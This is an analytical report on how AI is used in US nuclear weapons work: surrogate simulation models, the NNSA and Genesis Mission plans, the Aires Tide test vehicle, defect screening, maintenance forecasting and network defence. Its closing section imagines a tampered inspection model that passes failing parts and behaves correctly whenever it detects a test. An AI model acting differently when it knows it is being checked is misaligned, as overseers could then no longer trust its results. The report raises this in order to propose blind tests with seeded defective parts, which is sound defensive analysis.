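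The simulations run on physics codes, which divide an object into a mesh of small cells, calculate how the material in each cell moves and heats up over a very short time, and then repeat the calculation for the next moment. Smaller cells make the simulation more accurate but require much more computation. Halving their width in three dimensions makes eight times as many cells, and the time steps usually have to be half as long too, so the computer does about sixteen times the work. This is why weapons laboratories have bought the world's fastest computers for decades.

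A simulation code is only useful if its results match reality. To check this, designers can simulate an old nuclear test and compare the result with what the instruments recorded. They can also do experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. At Los Alamos, they use giant X-ray machines to film mock materials as they implode. At Livermore, they use the lasers of the National Ignition Facility to study how materials behave at very high temperatures and pressures. Each experiment covers only part of what happens in a warhead, so the old tests remain the only record of the whole process.

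Kim Budil, Livermore's director, writes in Roberts's collection that this approach has been "exceptionally effective", since the country has kept and modernised its warheads without needing another underground test. Budil has an interest in that conclusion, but the record supports it so far. However, the record mostly concerns warheads with previously tested designs, which matters for what AI might do next.

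### How a surrogate model works

Full simulations are too slow for some questions. A designer may want to compare thousands of versions of a part, or find out how much a result changes when the inputs are slightly uncertain. A surrogate model is a machine learning model trained on the results of a slow physics simulation so that it can approximate them quickly. Designers use one in four steps:

1. They decide which features may vary and within what limits, and run the full simulation for a wide spread of combinations.
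2. They train a model to predict the simulation's results from its inputs, holding back some runs to test it on.
3. They use the model to search through a large number of designs.
4. They run the most promising designs through the full code, and often add the results to the training data before searching again.

The computer time a surrogate model saves depends mostly on how many full simulations are needed to train it. Suppose a full simulation takes 10 hours and 10,000 designs need checking. Simulating them all would take 100,000 hours. A surrogate that is a thousand times faster could check them in 100 hours, but if training it required 1,000 full simulations, the total would be 10,100 hours, about a tenth of the original time rather than a thousandth. If training required 10,000 full simulations, the surrogate would save no time, because training alone would take as long as simulating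 every design.

In general, with *N* designs to check, *n* training runs, *k* final checks in the full code and a surrogate that is *s* times faster, the work shrinks by a factor of *N* / (*n* + *N*/*s* + *k*). Making the surrogate a million times faster instead of a thousand would hardly change the example, because the training runs already account for nearly all the work. Reusing the surrogate would make a much bigger difference. A surrogate that took 10,000 training runs but served for ten searches of the same size would replace a million hours of simulation with about 101,000, restoring the tenfold saving. This only works if the later searches stay within the limits the designers chose at the start.

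The surrogate in the example saves the designer's time as well as computer time. It gives an answer in 36 seconds instead of 10 hours, so the designer can try an idea, look at the result and try another straight away.

The last step matters because a search tends to pick out the surrogate's mistakes. Suppose that 20 of the 10,000 designs meet the requirements, and the surrogate recognises all 20 but also wrongly approves 1% of the others. It then approves about 120 designs, of which 100 are bad. Running all 120 through the full code takes another 1,200 hours and still leaves a nearly ninefold saving in time. A designer who skipped this step and chose one of the approved designs at random would pick a bad one five times out of six, even though the surrogate was right about 99% of all the designs.

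### The NNSA's strategy

*Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* (Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues, 2023) is the AI strategy of the NNSA, the agency responsible for American warheads. It reports that some surrogates are up to a thousand times faster than direct simulation "with only limited degradation in accuracy". It doesn't specify which problems those surrogates solved, and "up to" suggests that most had smaller speedups.

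The same strategy estimates that training typically takes tens of thousands to millions of samples, depending on the problem. A million separate 10-hour runs would take 10 million hours, which few searches could justify, but a sample does not have to be a whole simulation. If a surrogate replaces only one small calculation inside the physics code, such as looking up how a material responds to pressure, a single run can supply an enormous number of samples. Designers can also train a model mostly on fast, coarse simulations and correct it with a few detailed ones.

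Real data are much harder to get. Ahrens and colleagues acknowledge that they have few full-scale experiments and a limited number of underground tests to draw on, whereas companies could train their models on much of the internet. They propose filling the gap with simulated data. A surrogate trained this way learns to imitate the physics code, including its errors, so agreement between the two is not evidence that either matches a real warhead.

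Another proposal is physics-informed machine learning, in which engineers train a model with a penalty for outputs that break a known physical law, such as conservation of energy. This steers the model away from some wrong answers and can reduce the amount of training data needed, but an output can still be wrong without breaking any physical law.

The strategy also requires high-stakes decisions to use either already validated solutions or a human in the loop until engineers have better ways to judge whether a model is trustworthy. This is sensible, but a reviewer who can't see why a model gave an answer has little to review except the answer. Rerunning the design in the full code gives the reviewer a result to compare it with.

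### What the laboratories are running now

The Department of Energy writes in *AI*, a web page about national security, that surrogates are already "dramatically speeding up" simulations for stockpile stewardship. In October 2025 David Beck, then the nominee to run the NNSA's weapons programmes, told senators in written answers that the agency was using AI to maintain and modernise every current warhead (The Washington Times, 2025). A nominee has reason to sound enthusiastic, but Beck had more than 40 years' experience with nuclear weapons and was answering the committee that would vote on the appointment. The "in service" grade for simulation therefore looks secure, though it is unclear from either source how much of the work depends on AI.

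Much of the recent progress has other causes. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Livermore that was the world's fastest in mid-2025, moved to classified work at the end of that March. Designers used it almost at once for the annual assessment, running batches of three-dimensional simulations at medium resolution and several at high resolution. The NNSA's *Quarterly Highlights* (2025) reports this as a success for the machine and doesn't mention AI. The same newsletter describes several other speed-ups:

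| Job | Reported change | What the NNSA credits |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations for the annual assessment | "Rapid turnaround", with no figure | El Capitan |
| Building and testing a model of a whole W93 system | Six months to six weeks | Cooperation between two teams, with AI among their tools |
| Running that model | 35 times faster | AI tools, better ways of dividing up the model, and new graphics processors |
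| Simplifying a shape before simulating it | Hours or days to seconds | An AI agent |
| Estimating uncertainty | Up to about 100 times faster | Better statistical sampling |
| Calculating how radiation carries heat | Up to 4 times faster | Sharing the work more evenly among processors |

Simplifying shapes is the only task where the gain is attributed to AI alone. The W93, a warhead planned for American submarines, is the most impressive case, but the NNSA doesn't say how much of the 35-fold speedup came from the AI tools, the methods or the new hardware. Better statistics produced a larger gain with no reported help from AI. Although the W93 model runs 35 times faster, the whole job is only four times faster, presumably because people still have to build and check the model.

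Analysts need to simplify shapes before simulating them, which is tedious. An engineering drawing includes screw holes and rounded edges that may not affect the result but force the computer to use many tiny cells. At Sandia, an analyst can now ask an agent in plain English to remove every hole below a certain size, and it does so in under a second. The main risk is that it removes a hole that does affect the result. An analyst who spent two days removing holes by hand might have noticed, so the laboratories would be wise to use some of the time saved to compare results with and without the removed features.

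Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August 2025 that its Venado supercomputer was running o3, an OpenAI language model, on a secret network. OpenAI has since released much stronger models. Researchers from all three weapons laboratories share the machine, and the announcement lists the ageing of plutonium among the subjects they will study. Two years before the announcement, the NNSA had warned in its strategy that the need to protect secrets would make it difficult to use entirely commercial products. Installing the model on the laboratory's own closed machine is one way to avoid that difficulty.

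The next step is to have agents run the simulations. The Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Lab Agenda* for the 2026 fiscal year describes plans for two types. "Thinking" agents would propose hypotheses and weigh evidence, while "action" agents would write code, design experiments and carry out simulation campaigns. Managers wanted a prototype that staff across the laboratory could use, but the plan doesn't prove that the agents work. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* reports that researchers there have demonstrated a team of agents that can install a scientific program on a supercomputer, fix it when it fails and measure how it performs on different numbers of processors, with people checking the results.

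By December 2026 the Department of Energy was deploying AI agents across its laboratories and working towards a broader network, according to its undersecretary for science, Darío Gil (Dille (2026), in *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research*). Gil was talking about science in general, so his remark doesn't raise the grade for weapons work. NNSA (2026) describes two supercomputers planned for Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, built around Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, which the company designed largely for AI.

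A language model could be especially useful to new designers, who have never seen a nuclear test and whose older colleagues are retiring. In its strategy, the NNSA planned to train a model on classified documents as a "knowledge assistant" for them, and Budil imagines a "digital coworker" that finds out how earlier designers handled a similar problem. But new designers would also be the least able to recognise a wrong answer. The trained model would also be worth stealing, and a thief could copy it as a single set of files instead of having to remove rooms full of paper. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* puts models of ageing warheads at the less dangerous end of military AI, but warns that an insufficiently secure one could leak technical data.

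### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. It is a national programme to speed up science with AI, and the Department of Energy leads much of the work. The department first published 26 challenges for it. Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* counts seven of them as concerning nuclear weapons and national security. (An eighth, about materials "for Strategic Deterrence", arguably belongs with them.)

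Three of the seven are about threats from elsewhere: responding to a nuclear emergency, catching the spread of nuclear materials, and tracing such materials to their source. The other four concern the American arsenal. In the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, officials propose to use AI to:

- turn eight decades of test records, many still on paper or film, into data that a simulation can use;
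- plan experiments, and adjust them while they are running;
- connect the design of a warhead with its production, using surrogates for the physics;
- prepare safety documents, and set up and run large simulation campaigns.

The old records may be the most valuable of these for simulation, because they contain the real data that surrogates lack. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, told Scientific American that there was "no doubt" something interesting in them that nobody had found. The conversion will need careful checking, though. If software misreads one measurement from one of about a thousand nuclear tests, designers could adjust a physics code to fit the wrong value, whereas one misread label among a million photographs would hardly change a trained model.

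In July 2026 the administration expanded the programme. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* lists 33 challenges, and one of them is now openly about designing "conventional and nuclear weapon components and full systems". The department expects AI to cut their development time "from years to months". AI agents would turn requirements into simulations, build the meshes, propose the most informative experiments and sort the results, while physicists and engineers supervised and directed them. Another challenge would leave weapons professionals responsible for the most serious technical judgements.

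It is harder to tell how much of this has started. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes commitments from more than 15 agencies, for subjects including childhood cancer and the power grid, but gives no separate figure for weapons. The projects announced so far sound mostly civilian. Horwath's *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) describes 13 that those two laboratories will lead, in fields such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. Livermore will lead another 10, in areas including fusion, materials and quantum technology. The closest to weapons is Aires Tide, in which the three laboratories and a factory in Kansas City are trying out new ways to design flight test vehicles, using AI to help optimise the payload.

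Weapons projects could well be classified, so their absence from a press release is weak evidence that they don't exist. Civilian projects can also help weapons work indirectly. Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors Livermore on behalf of nearby residents, points out that about 89% of the laboratory's requested budget for 2027 is for nuclear weapons activities, and that work on fusion targets or supercomputing strengthens the staff and machines that weapons work also uses. The use of agents to design whole warheads should be classed as a funded programme, well behind the surrogates already in service.

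Lin places uses of AI in nuclear work on a range from benign to stupid. Checking the grammar of a policy memo is at the benign end, and letting a machine decide to launch, which Lin says nobody in the American government has proposed, is at the stupid end. Genesis falls in between. Using an agent to remove screw holes from a drawing is close to checking grammar. Using a surrogate is only slightly further along if its best designs are all run through the full code. Letting agents prepare the case for certifying a new warhead is further still, because a mistake could go unnoticed for years in a weapon that nobody will ever test.

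### Britain, France, Russia and China

The other nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises have the same reason to want better simulations. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in 1990, Britain in 1991, and France and China in 1996.

Britain and France are the easiest to connect with the American work. Ahrens and colleagues list Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment and France's atomic energy commission, which design those countries' warheads, among the existing partners of the NNSA's simulation programme, but don't specify whether the cooperation includes AI. The two countries also share an X-ray facility at Valduc in France under a 2010 treaty, so each has experimental data it could use to check a surrogate. Both laboratories would be well placed to adopt the American methods, but a computing partnership is not evidence that they have done so for warheads.

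Expertise in surrogates extends beyond the United States, and China has shown great skill in a closely related method. In 2020 Weile Jia, Han Wang and colleagues won the Gordon Bell Prize, the best-known award in supercomputing, for simulating 100 million atoms with a trained model in place of slow quantum calculations. Wang worked at the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics in Beijing, part of China's nuclear weapons laboratory. The simulation ran on Summit, a supercomputer at an American government laboratory. The research was open and concerned ordinary substances, so it rates as a research demonstration with no stated weapons use.

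Russia's weapons institute at Sarov sells civilian companies an engineering simulation package called Logos. People who can write such software could also train surrogate models on its results, but this is an inference from their abilities, so it can't support a grade.

The United States has an advantage in test data. It has carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests, compared with about 45 by China and six by North Korea. A rival can buy processors, hire programmers and copy published methods, but it has far fewer explosions to check its simulation codes against.

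### When a surrogate leaves its data

The main technical objection to surrogate models is that they can fail badly on designs unlike those in their training data. For example, a model trained on water between 20 and 90 degrees Celsius would fit a constant rise in temperature per unit of heat. It would then predict liquid water at 120 degrees, because its data didn't include boiling. If a process behaves differently past some threshold, a model trained on only one side of it can make wrong predictions about the other side with high confidence.

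Engineers can look for this by measuring how far a new design lies from the training runs, or by training several surrogates separately and treating disagreement between them as a sign that the prediction may be unreliable. Agreement doesn't prove the prediction is right, because models trained on the same runs can make the same mistakes, as early-warning models can.

The laboratories' best reply is that they run a final check in the full code, which includes the physics of the threshold if someone knew to include it. This answers most of the objection for designs close to tested ones, but the code itself may be extrapolating for designs further away. Budil writes that good physics models allow "confident predictions" for configurations that nobody has physically tested, if experiments and old tests support the models. That may be true, but the phrase doesn't specify how different a new configuration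 can be from tested ones.

Experiments could settle some of these doubts. Under the plans for Genesis, officials want AI to extract more information from each experiment, which would help. But they also hope to run fewer costly physical tests and to reduce the testing needed before new materials can go into weapons. A laboratory that replaces experiments with models will have fewer chances to discover that the models are wrong. It may have good reasons to drop a particular test, but it shouldn't count a model's own prediction that the test is unnecessary among them.

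Tri-Valley CAREs wants the promise of human oversight made specific, with clear standards on when the laboratories may use AI, independent checks, a record of the uncertainty in each result, and accountability when an AI-assisted recommendation is wrong. The laboratories already study uncertainty in their simulations, so these demands seem reasonable and mostly not very expensive. Independent checking is the hardest demand to meet, because nearly everybody qualified to do it works for one of the three laboratories.

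### Whether new designs would lead to new tests

Another objection is that AI could create political pressure for a nuclear test. A fast search can turn up unusual designs that no person would have tried. Budil presents this as a benefit, since the tools can evaluate thousands of configurations. But an unusual design is likely to be less similar to anything the country has exploded, so a laboratory director might have to certify a warhead with less confidence than before. If the government had already spent billions on the warhead, a single test could look like a cheap way to remove the doubt.

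The United States faced a version of this problem in the 2000s, when the NNSA held a competition to design the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new warhead that it would never test. It chose Livermore's design over one from Los Alamos partly because Livermore's was closer to designs from the testing era. Congress later refused to fund the warhead. The NNSA has also said that the W93 will rely on previously tested designs. In both cases the agency gave up some design freedom to avoid the need for a test, and it could do the same with AI by keeping the search close to tested designs.

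A search confined to familiar warhead designs would offer less of the rapid innovation that the laboratories now promise, so there will be pressure to widen it. US policy on nuclear testing has also become less predictable. In October 2025 President Trump said he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons. A few days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Scientific American reported in the summer of 2026 that data for Genesis would not come from nuclear weapons tests, "at least for now".

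AI could also reduce the pressure to resume testing. Better simulations of ageing warheads would make it easier for the laboratory directors to keep reporting that the arsenal works. A surrogate model can repeat a calculation thousands of times with slightly different inputs to show whether a worrying result is robust or depends on one uncertain number. AI probably makes a return to testing less likely when it is used to maintain existing warheads, but somewhat more likely when it is used to design very different ones.

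If one country resumed testing, others would probably follow, and the United States would have the most to lose in relative terms. Ten new explosions would increase the American test total by about 1% and the Chinese total by more than 20%. Chinese designers could use the new measurements to correct their physics codes and then train better surrogates on them. This is a strong argument against an American test, and AI makes it stronger because designers can learn more from each explosion.

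### Faster design and the arms race

The laboratories say openly that they want to work faster. Mason writes that during the Cold War it took about three years to go from full-scale engineering to a first finished warhead, while extending the life of an existing warhead now takes 10 to 12, though he acknowledges that the two jobs aren't directly comparable. Meanwhile, China is building up its arsenal quickly, and Russia has many more short-range nuclear weapons than the United States. Beck told senators that AI could give the country "a continued advantage" in designing and making nuclear weapons.

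Critics can reply that Russia and China will respond to any such advantage. A Chinese planner who reads in an official American document that new nuclear weapons will take months instead of years has to consider that this may be true. The sensible precautions would be to speed up Chinese design work and build more warheads in the meantime, and American officials would then cite both as reasons to go faster. Tri-Valley CAREs adds that public scrutiny of weapons work is already slow and limited, so if the work speeds up and the scrutiny doesn't, more of the work will be done before outsiders can object.

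Budil argues that speed can be stabilising because a country that can respond quickly to a surprise has less need to build weapons in advance, or to begin "destabilizing crash programs" when it falls behind. The argument has some merit, since a government confident that it could produce a new warhead in two years might keep fewer in reserve. But it works only if rivals believe that the country will use its speed to respond and not to get ahead, and Beck's remark about advantage gives them little reason to believe that.

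Faster design would also affect the size of the arsenal less than either side of this argument implies. If a warhead programme takes 12 years and design takes three of them, cutting the design work to three months would still leave nine years of engineering, production and certification. Los Alamos has committed to making at least 30 plutonium cores a year in 2028, and at that rate a thousand new ones would take more than 30 years. The plant at Savannah River should eventually add to the total, and designers can reuse old cores. Even so, unless the factories also became much faster, AI would probably change the design of American warheads well before it greatly increased their number.

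## Manufacturing, maintenance and network defence

However quickly warheads are designed, they still have to be built and then maintained for decades. The Kansas City plant, which makes most of their non-nuclear parts, has room for two production lines at once but now supports eight modernisation programmes. MacInnes reports in *How Is The U.S. Modernizing The Nuclear Tip Of The Spear?* that the plant's head, Eric Wollerman, told a forum in 2026 that it had delivered 277,000 components the year before. An overloaded factory has obvious uses for AI, and hardly anyone finds them alarming, mostly for good reasons.

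### Screening parts for defects

A model that screens parts needs pictures of good and bad ones, labelled correctly. Oak Ridge National Laboratory describes how researchers produced such a set for 3D-printed metal:

1. The aerospace company RTX printed the same part several times while an infrared camera and a visible-light camera recorded the process.
2. Inspectors scanned the finished parts with computed tomography (CT), which builds a three-dimensional image from X-rays and shows flaws inside the metal.
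3. Researchers aligned all the data as a stack of layers.
4. The software made a first attempt at marking flaws from the scans, and a person marked the rest.

A model trained this way can check the camera pictures for signs of flaws while the part is still in the printer, so inspectors can save the slow CT scans for suspicious parts. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has a similar system for direct ink writing, in which a nozzle lays down thin threads of material. The system measures the threads in each layer, and researchers demonstrated it on a production-scale part too large for an ordinary CT scanner.

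Ahrens and colleagues point out that weapons factories often make small batches of unusual parts, so examples of defects are scarce. If 1% of 200 parts are defective, a model has only two defective parts to learn from. Photographing every layer of 3D-printed parts helps, since 200 parts with 1,000 layers each give 200,000 pictures, although nearly all show good layers. Engineers can also print flawed parts on purpose to provide more examples of defects.

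A factory can be far more cautious than a missile warning centre because its false alarms do less harm. If the model wrongly rejects 5% of the good parts, the plant has to reinspect about ten and loses a few days, but a warning system with the same error rate would be useless.

The next step would be to let the measurements control the printer. In SIGNAL Media's *The LLNL Recruits Emerging Technologies for Nuclear Missile Modernization*, Livermore's Brad Wallin suggests that AI could help people adjust the process while they are printing a part. But if the camera drifted out of adjustment, an automatic printer could introduce defects into good parts, and an inspection using the same camera would miss them. The final inspection should therefore use a different instrument.

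### Digital twins and old records

A digital twin is a running computer model of one real component, based on that component's own measurements and history. (Some people use the term more loosely, including Budil, who described a twin to the same forum as a complete digital record of how a part was made, inspected and certified.) Ahrens and colleagues want to compare twins with surveillance data, the findings from inspecting warheads in the stockpile.

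Suppose a plastic cushion slowly thins and stops working once it has lost 0.5 millimetres. Its digital twin predicts a loss of 0.10 millimetres in the first ten years, but inspectors measure 0.14. At that rate the cushion will last about 36 years instead of 50. If the instrument is only accurate to 0.03 millimetres, though, anything from 29 to 45 years fits the measurement. A trained model can adjust dozens of uncertain quantities like this at once. It works best when ageing is gradual, because a seal that holds for thirty years and then cracks gives little warning.

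Inspectors also examine only a few warheads. For decades the American programme aimed to take apart about eleven of each type a year. Over two years, a sample of that size gives a 90% chance of finding a defect that affects one warhead in ten (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90), but only a 20% chance if the defect affects one in a hundred. The laboratories are developing ways to monitor components in place, which could supply data on individual warheads and reveal rare defects that sampling misses.

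When inspectors find a defect, engineers have to work out its cause and whether other warheads share it. Ahrens and colleagues propose speeding this up with a model trained on classified weapons data. Such tools commonly divide documents into short passages and convert each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software converts an engineer's question in the same way, retrieves the closest passages, and has a language model summarise them. An engineer who asks about cracked rings might then find a 1978 memo about brittle washers.

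Old records don't contain every answer. Budil said that designers were reading the original build books from Rocky Flats, the closed plutonium plant, "to understand what the secret recipe was". In the 2000s, the United States struggled to remake Fogbank, a secret material in the W76 submarine warhead. Engineers recreated the old process, but the product wasn't right. They eventually learned that an impurity in the original ingredients had been essential, and that modern cleaning removed it. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so even a perfect search of their notes would not have revealed it.

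### Aires Tide

In June 2026 the NNSA presented Aires Tide, its first product of the Genesis Mission. It is an 11-foot flight-test cone designed to measure the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would undergo on the way to its target. The three weapons laboratories built it with the Kansas City organisation.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* credits AI with designing the test vehicle's internal shape and structure, including where to put the sensors, and with helping researchers deal with heat and stress. Daniel Turner, who led Sandia's part of the project, says in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* that the team connected AI to its simulation software. An engineer could ask for a structure that held the payload in a certain place without overheating, and the AI would run simulations, compare the results and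 offer several designs. *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (Williams, 2026) identifies the AI as a commercial model on the laboratories' closed classified computers. A 3D printer then made the body as seven nested pieces in less than six days.

NNSA (2026) announced that the result was "15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing", but gave no cost or duration for the traditional method. In the best available comparison, Sandia says the work took five months, from October 2025 to March 2026, and normally takes about two years, which makes it about five times faster. For it to be seven times faster, the traditional method would have to take almost three years. Perhaps the NNSA counted only part of the work, or compared Aires Tide with a different vehicle.

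The cost claim is harder to check. A deputy director at Sandia said the laboratories were producing the vehicles "in weeks, at 15 times lower costs than traditional methods". The cost figure sounds like the cost of making each vehicle, which may leave out the supercomputers and the staff who designed it. Turner said the team has data for comparing costs and times, but gave no figures.

It is also unclear how much of the saving came from AI. The Kansas City organisation's New Mexico site had already 3D-printed a titanium test vehicle for a rocket flight by Los Alamos National Laboratory. In another series of launches, Los Alamos had tested about every six months, while traditional launches cost much more and happen once every few years. Printing and cheaper rockets could therefore explain much of the saving. In a fairer test, one team would design a vehicle with AI and another without it,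 and the same printer would make both.

The flight tests were much gentler than re-entry. In May, the team dropped two smaller versions from a balloon at about 32,000 feet and recovered one. Even without air resistance, a fall from that height would reach only about 440 metres a second, while an intercontinental warhead re-enters the atmosphere at around 7,000. Heating rises roughly with the cube of speed, so the drops would produce about 4,000 times less heating in air of the same density. They could check stability and electronics, but not whether the AI's design survives re-entry. Sandia used a research rocket to get real re-entry data in a separate project (Vigil, 2026, *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system*).

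Sandia calls Aires Tide a concept demonstrator that is "not for production". It is a good research demonstration of AI in designing test equipment. A warhead also contains plutonium and explosives and has to work after decades in storage, so the same factor of five or seven is unlikely to apply to warheads.

### Handing designs to the factory

Designers often discover late that a factory can't make what they have drawn, or can make it only with a different material. Each change then goes back and forth between sites. Turner said that one challenge for Aires Tide was making sure all the partners could share design files. Better networks could solve that problem without any AI.

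Some of that work has started. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's report on the 2025 fiscal year describes a new classified computing centre that the weapons sites share. Livermore and Kansas City have also tried a "digital thread", a continuous record of each part's life, for parts made by direct ink writing. Wallin hopes AI can use such data to improve the whole loop from design to production.

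*Aires Tide Designed with AI, Supercomputers, and 3D Printing* quotes "cutting qualification time" as one stated aim of Genesis. Qualification is the stage at which engineers show that the parts a factory makes will meet the requirements, and some of the time it takes is useful. In 2019 the NNSA delayed the B61-12 bomb and an upgrade of the W88 warhead by more than a year because a commercial capacitor that cost about five dollars might not last as long as the weapons. Early tests had gone well, but harsher ones exposed the weakness. The delay cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but the NNSA found the problem before it had built the weapons. A model trained on earlier parts that passed might well have recommended skipping the harsher tests.

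Brandon Williams, the NNSA's head, has made urgency a priority. He told Salem (2026), in *Williams seeks to shake up NNSA’s ‘business as usual’*, that the scientific work of recent decades had come "at the expense of production". When someone at the forum asked whether powerful simulations could make designers overconfident, Budil said that the laboratories needed "technical humility". The laboratories will find that harder to maintain as a delivery date approaches.

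Officials also want AI to prepare safety documents for hazardous sites. Before workers handle plutonium or explosives, analysts list what could go wrong, estimate how bad it would be, and specify precautions, such as a limit on how much plutonium may be in one place. AI could draft the repetitive parts and check that the same limit appears in every procedure.

Small errors in these documents can have large effects. In February 2014 a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground repository in New Mexico, which stayed closed for almost three years. A revised procedure had called for "organic" absorbent instead of inorganic, so workers packed the drum with organic cat litter, which reacted with the waste. A language model could catch an error like that, but it could also introduce one that looks just as plausible. If AI produces documents ten times faster and the number of reviewers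 stays the same, each document will get less attention.

### Forecasting repairs for bombers and missiles

Mechanics replace many aircraft parts after a fixed number of hours, whatever their condition. A forecasting model uses vibration, temperature and repair records to estimate the chance that a part will fail before its next inspection. If replacing a pump early costs $20,000 and a failure in flight costs $400,000, it makes sense to replace the pump once the chance of failure exceeds 5%.

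Bombers suit this method well. The Air Force has 76 B-52s, and every flight adds data on eight engines. Mechanics also find out fairly soon when the model is wrong, because a part they removed turns out to be healthy or one they left in place breaks. In May 2025 the Air Force raised the ceiling on its contract with C3 AI for this kind of software to $450 million. The contract covers aircraft in general, so the earlier grade of "funded programme" stands.

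Missiles provide much less data to learn from, since they stay in their silos and the Air Force test-fires only about four Minuteman IIIs a year. Five years without a failure would mean 20 successful flights, which by the 3/*n* rule shows only that the failure rate is probably below 15%. Forecasting should work better for equipment that runs all the time, such as a silo's pumps, power supplies and cooling. The Russian engineers who tested their neural network on air conditioners may therefore have chosen a useful subject.

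### Guarding the networks

Traditional intrusion detection compares network traffic with descriptions of known attacks, called signatures, so it can miss new attacks. A trained model instead learns normal traffic patterns (which machines exchange messages, when, and how much) and flags anything unusual. This should work better on NC3 networks than on ordinary office networks, because NC3 traffic consists of a narrower range of messages between known machines.

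Normal network traffic looks unusual in a crisis because staff open backup links, activate reserve command posts and send far more messages. If a model wrongly flags one message in 100,000, a rise from one million messages a day to ten million would increase false alarms from 10 to 100 a day, even if the messages looked no different. Operators also have to tell an attack from a breakdown. In October 2010, crews in Wyoming lost normal contact with 50 Minuteman missiles for about 45 minutes, and the Air Force traced the problem to a badly seated circuit card.

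The hardest choice is what network defence software may do without an operator's approval. An intruder can spread within seconds, which is a good reason to let the software disconnect a suspicious machine immediately. But if that machine is about to relay a launch order, disconnecting it defeats positive control, the assurance that authorised orders will be carried out. An enemy could try to provoke this response. A sensible compromise would let the software isolate office and maintenance computers automatically, but only alert an operator to suspicious activity on links that carry orders.

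The Nuclear Threat Initiative lists cyber operations among the nuclear-related areas AI is already entering, which fits the Pentagon work Scharre and Depp mention. Neither source names a system, so the grade is outside attribution. The Nuclear Threat Initiative also cites a September 2026 report in which the AI company Anthropic gave evidence that states and other groups had tried to use advanced AI for cyberattacks.

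Attackers can use AI to search software for flaws, write programs that exploit them, and compose convincing messages to a contractor's staff. Keeping a network off the internet makes it harder to attack, but not impossible. The Stuxnet program reached the offline controls of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz around 2009, probably on a USB stick. Old equipment has given some protection by being obscure. Until 2019, the Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in one system for nuclear messages. Newer networks will probably contain more commercial parts, which an attacker can buy and study.

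Defenders have an advantage because they own the source code and can run the same AI tools on it first. But they must test and certify each repair before installing it, while an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. AI therefore probably helps defenders most with systems still in development, such as those for the Sentinel missile, and helps attackers most against systems in service that take years to repair.

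### Why these uses meet less resistance

These uses are less controversial mainly because there is time to catch mistakes. A wrongly rejected part goes to a second inspector, and a bad maintenance forecast usually costs money or grounds an aircraft. People can also check the answer physically, by cutting open a part or taking a pump apart, whereas nobody can test a warning model against a real nuclear attack. The argument that data is plentiful is weaker. It holds for bomber engines and network traffic, but data on warhead parts and missile flights is nearly as scarce as in some of the more controversial uses.

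These safeguards rely on mistakes being independent. Suppose each of 400 warheads still has a 1% chance of a serious hidden defect after a model has inspected it. If the defects are independent, about four warheads will be defective, which a commander can plan around. If they all come from one blind spot in the model, there is a 99% chance that every warhead works and a 1% chance that none does. The average number of defective warheads is four in both cases, but in the second a country could lose a whole warhead type without knowing it.

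Something similar happened without AI in the 1960s, when the laboratories discovered that a safety device in the W47, a warhead for Polaris submarine missiles, could stick, and that perhaps three-quarters of the warheads in one version would have failed to explode. Inspectors who take apart a few warheads are very likely to find a defect this common, but only if their test can detect it. If they rely on the same AI model that passed the defective parts in the factory, they may pass them again.

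Someone who tampered with a maintenance tool could cause similar damage deliberately. Technicians connect the same test equipment to many missiles, so one corrupted model could mark failing parts as healthy across the force. It could also report false faults during a crisis and lead commanders to take working missiles out of service. Stuxnet likewise replayed normal readings to operators at Natanz while it damaged the centrifuges.

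Maintenance crews can guard against this by checking a random sample of parts with equipment from another supplier that shares no software with the first. Managers can also add parts with known defects to the inspection line without telling anyone. If the system catches all 60 of 60 such parts, its miss rate for that kind of defect is probably below 5%. The test parts have to look like any others, because whoever corrupted the tool could program it to work correctly whenever it detected a test.
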